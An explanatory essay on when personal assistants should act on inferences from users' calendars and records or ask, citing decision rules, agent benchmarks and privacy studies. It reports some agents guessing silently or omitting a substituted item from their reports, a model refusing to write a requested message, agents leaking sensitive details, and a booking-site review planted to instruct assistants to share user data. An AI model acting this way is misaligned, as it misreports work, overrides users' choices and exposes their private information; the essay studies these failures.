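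Usually only the user can say whether an assistant's inference was right. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) argues that evaluating personalization in AI research tools requires real users, and describes 90-minute sessions with them. A similar study of booking assistants could ask people to mark the entries in their own calendars that would have ruled out a particular flight. It would probably have to be small, but it could cover entries like "pickup" and promises that nobody wrote down.

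## When to act on an inference and when to ask

Once an assistant has found "pickup" on Lena's calendar, it can buy the flight she asked for anyway, work around the entry without telling her, or ask her about it. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the constraint is real
- L, the loss from breaking it if it is real
- A, the loss from respecting it if it isn't
- c, the cost to the user of answering a question

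If p is the probability that the constraint is real, ignoring it has an expected loss of p × L, where L is the loss from violating a real constraint. Silently respecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, where A is the loss from respecting a constraint that doesn't exist. Asking the user has a loss of c, provided the answer is right. The assistant should therefore ask when c is smaller than both expected losses.

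If Lena never typed "pickup", the assistant has only her 30 Thursday meetings, none at 17:00, which put the probability that something blocks the slot at 74%. A client now suggests a call at 17:00 on Thursday, and the assistant could propose 15:00 instead. Breaking a real constraint would cause Lena $50 worth of trouble, and asking her a question would cause $2 worth. The loss from moving the call needlessly is $5 if the client barely minds and $20 if the client has to rearrange other work.

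| Loss from moving the call needlessly | Accept 17:00 | Silently propose 15:00 | Ask Lena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 37 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 20 | 37 | 5.2 | 2 |

In the first case the assistant should propose 15:00, and in the second it should ask. The probability is the same in both, so a fixed confidence threshold such as "ask if less than 80% sure" would get one of them wrong.

Equivalently, the rule is to ask when p is between c/L and 1 − c/A. Here that range is 4% to 60% if A, the penalty for a needless move, is 5, and 4% to 90% if it is 20.

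If there is a 69% probability that Lena's "pickup" entry conflicts with the 16:40 flight, buying that flight has an expected loss of 690 dollars. The 19:30 costs 37 dollars more, so buying it without asking has an expected loss of about 11 dollars. Asking is better than either, at a cost of 2 dollars. If the assistant already knew that Lena had a seven-year-old, which raised the probability to 95%, buying the 19:30 without asking would be very slightly better.

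### LookOut

Eric Horvitz developed this kind of rule for LookOut, an assistant that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook, and described it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

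Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome, such as acting when the user wanted help or asking when the user didn't. The expected value of each option then varies linearly with the probability that the user wants help, and the best option changes at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. Users could change the values or set the thresholds directly.

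The thresholds can also change with circumstances. Unwanted help is more annoying when someone is concentrating on another task, so the assistant should be surer before it acts. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before they accepted help with them. He wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler, so if it asked a question and got no response, it apologised and disappeared.

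LookOut's mistakes did little harm because a wrong guess still showed the user roughly the right part of the calendar. A wrong guess about Lena's flight might leave her with a ticket she can't return. But Horvitz's principle that an uncertain assistant should prefer to do less and do it correctly still applies. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the whole week. An assistant unsure about "pickup" could show Lena the 16:40 and 19:30 flights side by side and leave the purchase to her.

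*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest score, but only if that score is positive. With two possible actions and a reliable answer, this reduces to the rule above.

### What a question costs

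The 2-dollar figure is the least certain part of these calculations because it depends on what else Lena is doing and, increasingly, on how many other agents are waiting for her. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search the records for a missing detail, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They prove that no method that ranks questions by considering each agent separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and in simulations its cost was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules.

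They also give a formula for when to stop searching. If the answer is in the records with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p α (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p (1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that some message shows who is collecting the child this week, and each search has a 50% chance of finding such a message if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. After a few failures it is better to ask Lena. The assistant can compare hotels while it waits for her answer, and withdraw the question if the message turns up. Wang and colleagues find that an agent can be better off asking sooner when it has other work to do while it waits.

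A question can also help less if the assistant asks it late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 agent tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. In one set of tasks, agents that learned their true goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. That fell to 39% if they learned it 70% of the way through, about the same as if they never learned it. Learning a missing constraint late did less harm in a set of coding tasks, where the success rate was 81% with early information, 68% with very late information and 56% with none. But a coding agent can usually revise its work, whereas an answer about Lena's flight loses most of its value once the assistant has paid.

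On their own, the models Gulati and colleagues tested didn't time their questions well. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, but on average its first question came 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives each question a fixed penalty and assumes that some answers are wrong. If the assistant always acts on the answer, and e is the probability that it is wrong, the expected penalty for asking is c + e × (pL + (1 − p)A). For the client's call, with A at 20, a 5% error rate raises this penalty from 2 to 4.1, which is still lower than the 5.2 for moving the call without asking. A 10% error rate raises it to 6.2, so the assistant should move the call without asking.

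However, the rule undervalues questions whose answers the assistant can reuse. Asking about one call would have taken 2 dollars' worth of Lena's time to avoid an expected loss of 1.3 dollars, so the assistant was right not to ask. But if ten similar calls are likely this year, the expected loss from moving them all is 13 dollars, and it is well worth asking her once, "Do you need to keep 17:00 free every Thursday?" Active Inverse Reward Design chooses its questions on similar grounds.

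### Acting first and saying so

The assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by doing something reversible and telling the user what it assumed. For the client's call, it could provisionally propose 15:00, keep 17:00 open for a day, and write to Lena: "I avoided 17:00 because you never have meetings then." If reading this costs her 50 cents and correcting it costs 3 dollars, the expected cost is 0.50 + 0.26 × 3, or about 1.3 dollars, which is less than the cost of asking.

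The advantage of acting without asking first depends on Lena reading the message in time. If there is a 20% chance that she overlooks it and the needless move goes ahead, at a loss of 20, the expected loss rises to about 2.2 and asking is slightly better. A note at the bottom of a long summary is therefore a poor substitute for asking. For the flight, the assistant could reserve the 19:30 if the airline offers a free hold, and mention the pickup in the same message as the price.

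*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask the user a question or answer right away. A language model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates how the user would reply to a question or correct a finished answer, and chooses the option with the higher net expected value. In tests on ambiguous questions where simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods compared, and the total number of questions and corrections was also lower.

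REVOIR also did well when it had to ask before acting. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when given more time to think. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra time to improve their answers rather than to check whether they needed more information. However, REVOIR plans only one step ahead, so it too may undervalue a question whose answer would be useful for months.

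### Knowing what to infer and what to ask

An agent can apply the rule only if it notices that it is making a choice. *iPrefBench*, a test from October 2026, separates missing details that the user's history settles (inferable) from those that only the user can supply (ask-only). If someone asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, past reservations identify the restaurant but not the time or the number of guests.

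The test has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The tasks all concern one invented user, Jordan Avery, whose log contains 3,051 past events. The researchers tested seven agents. Each could read the whole log and question a simulated Jordan, who answered only what the agent asked.

The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but fully succeeded in only 47.7% of the tasks. It got 76% of the inferable decisions right and 51% of the ask-only ones. No agent asked for more than about 44% of the ask-only details. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of them but got 39% of the ask-only decisions right, so it probably guessed many correctly. A user who saw only those correct guesses might trust the agent too much.

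The researchers also examined the failed attempts of two agents by hand and found four types of error.

| | Only the user knew the answer | The history contained the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent overlooked the choice | Silent default: it booked a trip on the dates the app had filled in | Missed inference: it ignored Jordan's habit of choosing a bar seat |
| Agent noticed but chose wrongly | Silent guess: it ordered a car for four when "with friends" meant five people | Wrong inference: it started recording a run, though Jordan had switched to cycling |

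At least one of these errors occurred in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failed attempts and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Qwen's written reasoning often included the question of whether to ask, but ended by justifying a guess.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent look for gaps and ask about them before it starts. The researchers tried this with both agents.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | With questions first | Qwen3.8-27B | With questions first |
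| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks fully successful | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Ask-only details requested | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Share of requests that were useful | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

A request counts as useful here if it covers an ask-only detail that the agent hasn't already asked about. For Sonnet, the step added 113 messages and about 15 successes per 100 tasks, or nearly eight messages for each extra success. At 2 dollars a message, the step is worthwhile if a failed task costs the user more than about 15 dollars. It would make sense for flights, but probably not for restocking the fridge. Users who tire of pointless questions may also stop reading questions carefully, which would make their answers to the useful ones less reliable.

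#### When the past is a poor guide

Some tasks were deliberately designed so that Jordan's history would be a poor guide. In 11, the request contradicted an old habit, as when someone who takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. In 10, recent behavior differed from the long-run pattern, such as a switch from window to aisle seats. In the other 13, the preferred option was unavailable.

Agents made worse personal choices than usual in the first two groups, though they carried out the required actions about as well. When an option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent did better on details it could learn only by asking. Agents seem to notice an obstacle on the screen more readily than uncertainty about what the user wants. Even so, one agent that found a cream-coloured tumbler unavailable ordered a pink one and didn't mention the colour in its report.

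These groups are small, but they matter for Lena. A 17:00 conflict doesn't appear on an airline's website, so nothing on the screen prompts the assistant to stop and ask.

#### How much history helps

Qwen got 35% of the inferable decisions right with no access to the log and 63% with the 50 events most similar to the request. Beyond a small set of relevant events, more history didn't help, even when the agents could read the full log.

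Ask-only decisions hardly improved. The share of ask-only details that Qwen requested fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as it received more history. An agent with a long record may be more likely to treat a past pattern as the answer to a question about today.

The levelling off probably doesn't apply to every kind of record. A similarity search easily finds past reservations when someone asks for their usual restaurant, but PACE showed that it often misses records like "pickup". Fifty events might be enough to learn that Lena likes aisle seats but still omit the one that rules out the 16:40.

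"Pickup" also falls between the test's two categories, since a 69% chance of a standing commitment makes it neither clearly inferable nor clearly ask-only. The test has no details like this because reviewers changed Jordan's records wherever the evidence for an inferable detail was weak or mixed. The costs in the decision rule matter most in such cases.

### Do people want silent inference?

The fourth premise of the argument for using records was that people would want an assistant to act on those records without being asked. Good secretaries do this routinely. If a user had to confirm that they still want an aisle seat and still can't attend two meetings at once, having an assistant book their travel would save them little effort.

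Some evidence suggests that even a polite question can keep people from carrying out a decision. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had 360 people manage an imaginary $10,000 investment with a scripted assistant. Each person first worked with the assistant on a letter supporting the investment, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant simply wrote the letter, 88% sent it, compared with 61% when it first asked whether they wanted to hear its view. Some of those who didn't send the letter may have had good reasons to reconsider, so the effect isn't purely harmful. But Yang recommends saving such interruptions for decisions with high enough stakes.

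The same experiment is also the best evidence against silent inference. For one group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, in line with the earlier conversation, and didn't mention the change. Of the 60 people in that group, 45 sent the letter, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, the group thought the assistant had questioned their decision no more than an assistant that did as it was told. Similarly, if an assistant books the 19:30 without telling Lena why, she might never learn about the $94 flight, and so could never correct the assumption behind the choice.

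Errors of this kind could also reinforce themselves. If the assistant silently keeps Lena's Thursday afternoons free, her calendar soon contains more free Thursday afternoons, which look like more evidence that she wants them free. An assistant should therefore not count arrangements it made on a guess as evidence for that guess.

Assistants already tend to use what they know about people too freely. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that adding memory to conversational agents lowered their scores on a test of over-personalization by 26% to 61%. *PersonaMem-v3* gives the example of an agent that has seen a user's schedule and responds to a question about buying a car with a lecture about preparing for an upcoming presentation, a real commitment that has no bearing on the request.

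#### Paternalism

A more basic objection is that silent inference is paternalistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically if they interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will do the person good. If the assistant buys the 19:30 because it predicts Lena will regret the 16:40, it comes close to meeting all three conditions, though it doesn't quite meet the third if it is also acting for the child.

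How serious this is depends on whose aims the assistant serves. Philosophers call paternalism "weak" if it corrects only the means people choose to reach their own ends, and "strong" if it overrides the ends themselves. Avoiding the 16:40 is weak paternalism at most, because Lena presumably wants to collect her child. Booking a more expensive hotel with a gym because the assistant thinks she should exercise would be strong paternalism. Records can easily make strong paternalism look weak, since her gym payments can look like proof that exercise is her own goal. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motivations from how they use a computer, warns that AI output often sounds authoritative and so hides the subjective judgments behind it. It suggests letting users edit what the system proposes.

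Lena could remove much of the objection by consenting in advance. If she told the assistant once to work around family events and never to spend more than 50 dollars extra without checking, buying the 19:30 would be following her instructions. Without such permission, the fourth premise is fairly safe for a choice that costs her almost nothing and that she can easily see and reverse, but doubtful for one that costs money or contradicts what she said.

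### When an instruction conflicts with a pattern

An explicit instruction should normally override an inferred pattern. The instruction is newer, it concerns this Thursday rather than Thursdays in general, and it may reflect something the records don't show. Even if the assistant has read the pattern correctly, Lena is free to change the commitment.

Models differ in whether an earlier conversation stops them from carrying out a later request. Yang had six models spend ten rounds discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The simulated executive then reversed the decision and asked for a message to carry out the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a usable message in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. In a test of five models without the earlier conversation, all of them wrote every message requested. When the executive later invited an opinion,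 GPT-5.5 gave one based on the history every time, so the history evidently shaped its opinion without stopping it from writing the message.

A user's latest request usually takes priority, but not over an earlier instruction meant to prevent such requests. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant had an explicit instruction to rely on, and a pattern it had only inferred would not have the same authority.

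An instruction overrides a pattern only on the points it covers. If Lena asks for "the cheapest flight on Thursday", the assistant still has to work out whether she considered 17:00. If she writes "Book the 16:40, my sister is doing the pickup", the assistant knows she did. It is harder to tell when she looks at the list of flights and types "Book the 16:40", because she has chosen a flight without mentioning the pickup.

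She may have made other arrangements, or she may have forgotten what day it is. By the earlier estimate, there is about a 5% chance that she minds missing the pickup. Even at that low chance, a possible loss of 1,000 dollars means an expected loss of 50 dollars, and buying the 19:30 instead has an expected loss of 35 dollars. Asking her is much better than either, because it costs only 2 dollars.

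In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argues that a bystander may pull someone back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible and not certain, Mill thinks the bystander should warn them and let them choose. Lena's assistant is uncertain about the danger and has time to warn her. The philosopher Joel Feinberg took a similar view. He thought others may step in to inform someone who isn't acting fully voluntarily, but must respect a voluntary choice made afterwards.

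The warning should name the calendar entry, as in "You have 'pickup' at 17:00 on Thursday. Is someone else going?" If the assistant only asks "Are you free at 17:00 on Thursday?", a user who has forgotten the pickup will say yes. If the user says that her sister is doing the pickup, the assistant should buy the 16:40 without arguing.

If Lena doesn't reply, the assistant should wait or place a hold for as long as the fare allows. If it has to choose, the figures of 50 and 35 seem to favor the 19:30, but they include only the extra fare as the loss from overruling her. If the annoyance and lost trust from overruling an explicit choice are as bad for her as losing another 20 dollars, the expected loss from buying the 19:30 rises to 54, and the assistant should do as she said.

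## The privacy cost of reading and using the records

To warn Lena about the pickup, the assistant has to read her calendar, which also contains her medical appointments and her colleagues' names. This can reduce her privacy in three ways. Access exposes her records to the assistant and to the company that runs it. Inference can reveal private facts that none of the records state. Disclosure occurs when the assistant reveals something about her to an outsider, for example by sending an email or making a booking. The three don't always occur together. An assistant that sees only Thursday's calendar might still mention a clinic appointment to a client, while one that reads everything might never pass any of it on.

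### What the records expose

Much of what calendars and payments reveal comes from regular patterns. A standing appointment at a dialysis clinic reveals an illness, Friday evenings always kept free after sunset suggest a religion, and monthly payments to a debt adviser suggest money trouble. The records also expose other people. Lena's "pickup" entry, combined with an email from the school, shows where a child will be waiting at 17:00 every Thursday.

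Removing names from such records protects people less than it seems to. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with the names and card numbers removed. Knowing only the shop and day of four purchases was enough for an outsider to pick out the records of 90% of people. Knowing the price as well raised the risk of identification by 22% on average.

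The outsider still has to learn about the four purchases and know that the person is in the data. A colleague who has gone to lunch with Lena four times could easily know about four of her purchases. Once the colleague found her record, they could read all her other payments, including any to a clinic or a lawyer.

Lena's assistant already knows her name, so the study matters mainly for copies that a company keeps after removing names. Such copies can leak. According to Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, OpenAI found 53 cases in which its own agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymized user data in training. OpenAI says the anonymization should make the images hard to trace to anyone, but an image, like a list of purchases, can identify someone even without a name.

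Lena can decide whether to connect her accounts, but her sister, her child and her clients have no say, even though their messages and plans are in those accounts. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raised this problem about an earlier OpenAI agent, asking what happens to a family's or an employer's data when the agent reads a user's calendar and email. Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026) relays a Wired report, based on internal instructions that a researcher extracted, that Meta's Muse automatically builds a page about each person in the user's life. The pages include birthdays, shared interests and the history of the relationship, and they can cover people who have never used Muse.

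A page like this might record that Lena's sister sometimes does the pickup, which would help the assistant interpret a Thursday request. But when the sister agreed to help Lena, she never consented to a company keeping a profile of her.

### What current agents can read and keep

OpenAI says its dots can connect to Google Drive and to plugins for health and financial information, as well as to email and calendars. It suggests that a dot might notice a subscription that has quietly gone up in price. To do that, the dot has to see a series of payments. OpenAI's payment feature hides the user's card details from both the dot and the shop. This protects the card number from theft, but it doesn't hide what the payments reveal about the user.

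Disconnecting an account stops future access through that connection but doesn't undo past access. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, which covers connected apps in general, says that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete chats, saved files or memories. Turning memory off doesn't disconnect the app. ChatGPT may also share relevant parts of a conversation with the connected app, along with relevant memories if the settings permit. If Lena wanted her assistant to forget her calendar, she would have to disconnect it and then check her chats, saved files and memories for calendar information.

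ChatGPT may create an indexed copy of the data in a connected Google app, such as Calendar, and keep it in sync, according to an OpenAI help page quoted in a digital agency's guide (Digital Applied, 2026). The copy makes searching faster, but it means the assistant also reads the calendar when no request requires it.

OpenAI's announcement of wider access to dots and Meta's launch announcement for Muse give no retention periods for the records those agents read. For ordinary saved chats, Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that OpenAI schedules deletion within 30 days of the user deleting the chat, with exceptions for de-identified data and for legal or security reasons.

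Meta lets users choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it, keeps a log of what Muse has done, and says that it doesn't share users' conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. Users can also tell Muse to forget specific things, but Lena can only ask it to forget what she knows it has learned. If Muse had inferred that she was ill without telling her, she might never think to ask it to forget that.

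By default, Meta can use what people put into Muse to train its models, according to Infobae. Users can turn this off, and Meta told Scripps News that opting out also covers earlier interactions. When Muse launched, Meta could still access the data stored for each user. It announced a version for later in 2026 that would encrypt everything with a key only the user holds. This would greatly reduce the privacy risk from access to the data, but it wouldn't stop Muse from sending something private to the wrong person.

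### Facts that no record states

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. A patient tells a doctor about a symptom, and the doctor may tell a specialist, but telling the patient's employer the same thing would break the norms of medicine. This is a better test than secrecy of whether the assistant has treated Lena's information properly, because a cashier or anyone behind her in the queue can see her gluten-free groceries.

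To apply the test, we have to identify who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes between them. Here are four flows that could start with Lena's groceries:

- The shop uses her order to pack her bag. This is what she expected when she ordered.
- Her assistant asks a Chicago restaurant for a gluten-free meal. Diners normally tell restaurants such things, so this is fine if the meal is for her and she wants one.
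- Her assistant tells her employer's travel desk that she has coeliac disease. The desk might need to know about a meal but has no need for a diagnosis.
- Her assistant's maker uses the groceries to guess her health and adjust what it offers her. She shared her receipts to get help with errands, so the purpose has changed even though no other person has seen them.

The last flow includes an inference, which creates new information that has no norms of its own. It seems reasonable to apply the norms for that kind of information, so a guess about Lena's health should get the same protection as other health information, even though it was drawn from a shopping list.

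The inference can also be wrong. Suppose 1% of shoppers have coeliac disease, and 90% of them buy gluten-free food every month, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of every 10,000 shoppers, 90 with the disease and 495 without it would then be regular buyers, so only about 15% of regular buyers would have the disease. An assistant that stored "Lena has coeliac disease" because she buys gluten-free food every month would probably be wrong. Storing "someone in Lena's household buys gluten-free food" would be more accurate, less sensitive and just as useful for choosing a restaurant.

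### The law on deduced facts

European law has moved towards treating deduced facts like stated ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information that reveals certain facts about a person, including their health, religion and sexual orientation. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific justification to process it.

In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their private interests. An ethics commission then published parts of the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. Names aren't on the list of sensitive data, but a reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court ruled that publishing data that can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing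 sensitive data.

A 2024 ruling, in case C-21/23, is closer to the case of Lena's groceries. It concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The court held that customers' orders were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. The connection between the medicine and the customer's health needed only to be probable.

The rulings don't settle whether a year of gluten-free receipts is health data before anyone draws a conclusion from it. If it is, almost any long purchase history is sensitive, because it will include a cough medicine or a religious book somewhere. If it isn't, a company could avoid the rules by storing receipts and deducing the illness only when needed. The list of specially protected data also omits, for example, debt, which many people would rather reveal to nobody.

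Under the GDPR's general principles, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, not use it in ways incompatible with them, and limit it to what those purposes require. These principles are hard to apply to a general assistant, because the stated purpose might be "helping Lena" and almost any data could help. They are much easier to apply to a single task, such as booking Thursday's flight.

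The GDPR doesn't cover what Lena does for purely personal reasons, so she can keep her sister's birthday in her own calendar without asking her permission. But this exemption doesn't extend to a company that provides the means of processing the data. The sister may therefore have rights against the assistant's maker that she doesn't have against Lena.

### What a polite email gives away

An assistant can reveal a private fact without naming it. Suppose it emails a hotel to ask for blackout curtains, a room far from the lifts and no coffee after 15:00. Each request is harmless, but together they suggest that the guest has insomnia. Direct disclosure is fairly easy to detect by comparison. Infobae mentions a YouTuber whose Muse offered his home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace.

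*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls this inferential leakage and measures it in 950 cases. Each case combines one of ten invented people, one of ten sensitive attributes and one of ten routine messages that the assistant has to answer, such as a request for travel details. The paper leaves out implausible combinations, such as a pregnant man. The attributes include diabetes, gout, Judaism, Islam and low income. The assistant sees 27 ordinary facts about the person and three notes, based on realistic records, that point to the attribute.

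A different model read only the assistant's reply and made at most three guesses about the writer's private attributes. Huang and colleagues ran each case with an ordinary prompt and with one telling the assistant to include only the personal details the recipient needed. The table shows how often the replies named the attribute and how often that model could infer it within three guesses.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
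| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The privacy prompt almost eliminated direct disclosure in most of the models, but GPT-6.1-Sol's replies still let a reader guess the attribute in a quarter of cases, or 21.0% if the reader had only one guess. A company that searched its assistant's emails for the word "diabetes" would miss these indirect disclosures.

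A reader might name the right attribute by luck or because of something else in the person's life. Huang and colleagues therefore ran every case again with the same person and message but without the three sensitive notes, and subtracted the second rate from the first. If the reader named diabetes in 30% of cases with the notes and 5% without them, the inference figure would be 25%. The inference figures in the table are these differences, so they measure the effect of the notes.

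They are also worst-case figures. The assistant wrote five replies in each case, and Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of the five revealed the attribute, because a disclosure can't be taken back. The rate for a single email could be as low as about 5% for GPT-6.1-Sol under the privacy prompt. The reader was also told to look for private facts, unlike a hotel clerk. But a hotel chain could have a model read every message it receives, and one assistant may send Lena's hotels and clients hundreds of messages a year.

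Under the ordinary prompt, raising GPT-6.1-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high cut the share of cases in which it named the attribute from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the reader's first guess was still right in 35.4% of cases, down from 42.2%. Removing the attribute's name from the assistant's notes did little to prevent correct guesses. Under the privacy prompt, the reader's first guess was right in 20.6% of cases when the notes listed insulin and a glucose monitor but never mentioned diabetes, compared with 21.0% for the original notes. An assistant that reads Lena's receipts could therefore reveal a diagnosis that appears nowhere in her files.

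Huang and colleagues counted only cases in which the assistant could complete the task without accommodating the sensitive attribute. Most leaks happened because the assistant tried to help by accommodating it anyway. In their main example, it asks a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A diabetic traveller may want the refrigerator, but the assistant could ask whether the room has one without giving a reason. Many guests want to keep drinks cold, so the question would reveal little.

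Likelihood ratios explain why this works. People with diabetes are only slightly more likely than others to request a refrigerator, but people with a condition to treat are far more likely than others to request one for storing medical supplies. The breakfast order adds to the evidence, so the assistant might ask the hotel about the room and leave Lena to order her own breakfast.

The same approach would help with Lena's calls. If a client suggests Thursday at 17:00, the assistant can reply that 15:00 would suit her better, without adding that she is never free at 17:00, which would tell the client something about the rest of her life. If no wording would hide the fact, Huang and colleagues think the assistant should explain the risk to the user and get approval before sending the message.

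### When both sides have assistants

Disclosure is harder to avoid in scheduling, because the assistants have to exchange some information to find a time. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they exchange. Five assistants, each with a private 16-slot calendar, had to schedule five meetings one at a time, with three participants in each. Some existing entries could be moved for a penalty, and others couldn't be moved. The entries had private descriptions, some very sensitive, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic.

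None of the seven models tested revealed a private description, but their instructions explicitly prohibited sharing such details with people outside the event. The assistants did reveal when their users were busy and how hard their calendar entries would be to move. To measure this, Zou and colleagues asked each assistant after every meeting how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes in the right direction. When all entries were equally hard to move, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest leakage score, 19.2, and Llama 4 Maverick the lowest, 5.3. These scores are probably too low, because an outside judge that read the messages found more leakage than the assistants reported.

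An assistant that shares less information can harm other people. When some calendar entries mattered more than others, GPT-5.4 Mini leaked less private information than most of the models, but it caused the most avoidable disruption and distributed it the most unevenly. It offered times as often as the others but mentioned its constraints or the importance of its entries in only 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the rest, so the other assistants couldn't tell which entries mattered. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the fairest results, so whether privacy reduces fairness depends on which information the assistant withholds.

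Meetings are harder to schedule when an assistant shares nothing about its user's calendar. Zou and colleagues also ran fixed scheduling procedures that don't use language models. One leaked nothing by their measure and scheduled fewer than half the meetings, while another shared how inconvenient every slot was and scheduled all of them. A sensible middle course for Lena is to tell a client's assistant that Thursday at 17:00 would be very hard to move, without saying why. The client learns that something important happens then, which is some loss of privacy, but has a good reason to choose another time.

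### Details handed to providers

A booking site is a different kind of recipient because it may try to collect more information than it needs. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models with downloadable weights on simulated bookings, such as flights, restaurants and flats. Each assistant had 12 personal details about its user, including a passport, a Social Security number and a health condition. The user told it to share only what the service needed and to ask before sharing two particular details.

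Liu then changed one thing at a time. When the booking form had two extra fields marked "recommended", the share of attempts in which the assistant sent an unneeded detail rose from 2.4% to 58%. The share in which it sent a highly sensitive one, such as the Social Security number or the health condition, rose from 1.9% to 24%. The site didn't have to deceive the assistant or threaten to refuse the booking to get these details.

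In some versions, a hostile review on the site also told AI assistants to put two of the user's details in the notes. At least one detail reached the provider in 41% of these attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review. Even without any pressure, assistants told the provider about the user's health condition in 45 of 2,567 ordinary bookings, usually in the free-text notes.

The most common failure was sending a detail without asking, even though the user had asked to be consulted about it. This happened in 22% of ordinary bookings. Only about 43% of the situations required a consent question, so the assistants skipped it roughly half the time it was needed. The service almost always needed the detail, and the user may well have agreed to share it, but never got the chance to refuse or to choose another provider.

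The models that followed their users' wishes best tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so asking more questions in general doesn't explain why they were careful. Gemma-4-31B, the best of them, asked 82% of the required questions and about three unnecessary ones per 100 bookings. A simple rule-based program asked every required question and no others, so the task is possible.

Liu also tried a filter that hid optional fields, reviews and promotional labels from the assistant. It cut unneeded sharing from 8.8% to 0.3% in one of the two models tested and from 9.9% to 2.9% in the other. It couldn't fix the consent problem, which came from the user's own rules. The models were open ones rather than the strongest available, and they ran with little or no extended reasoning, so a leading assistant might do better. But the tests were also easier than real use, because Liu's users stated their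 privacy rules outright, whereas Lena has probably never told her assistant which details it should ask about.

### Reading less

The simplest way to reduce the loss of privacy is to show the assistant less. A free/busy view shows when Lena is busy but not what she is doing. This seems at first to remove the most useful evidence, because the assistant's estimate depended on the word "pickup".

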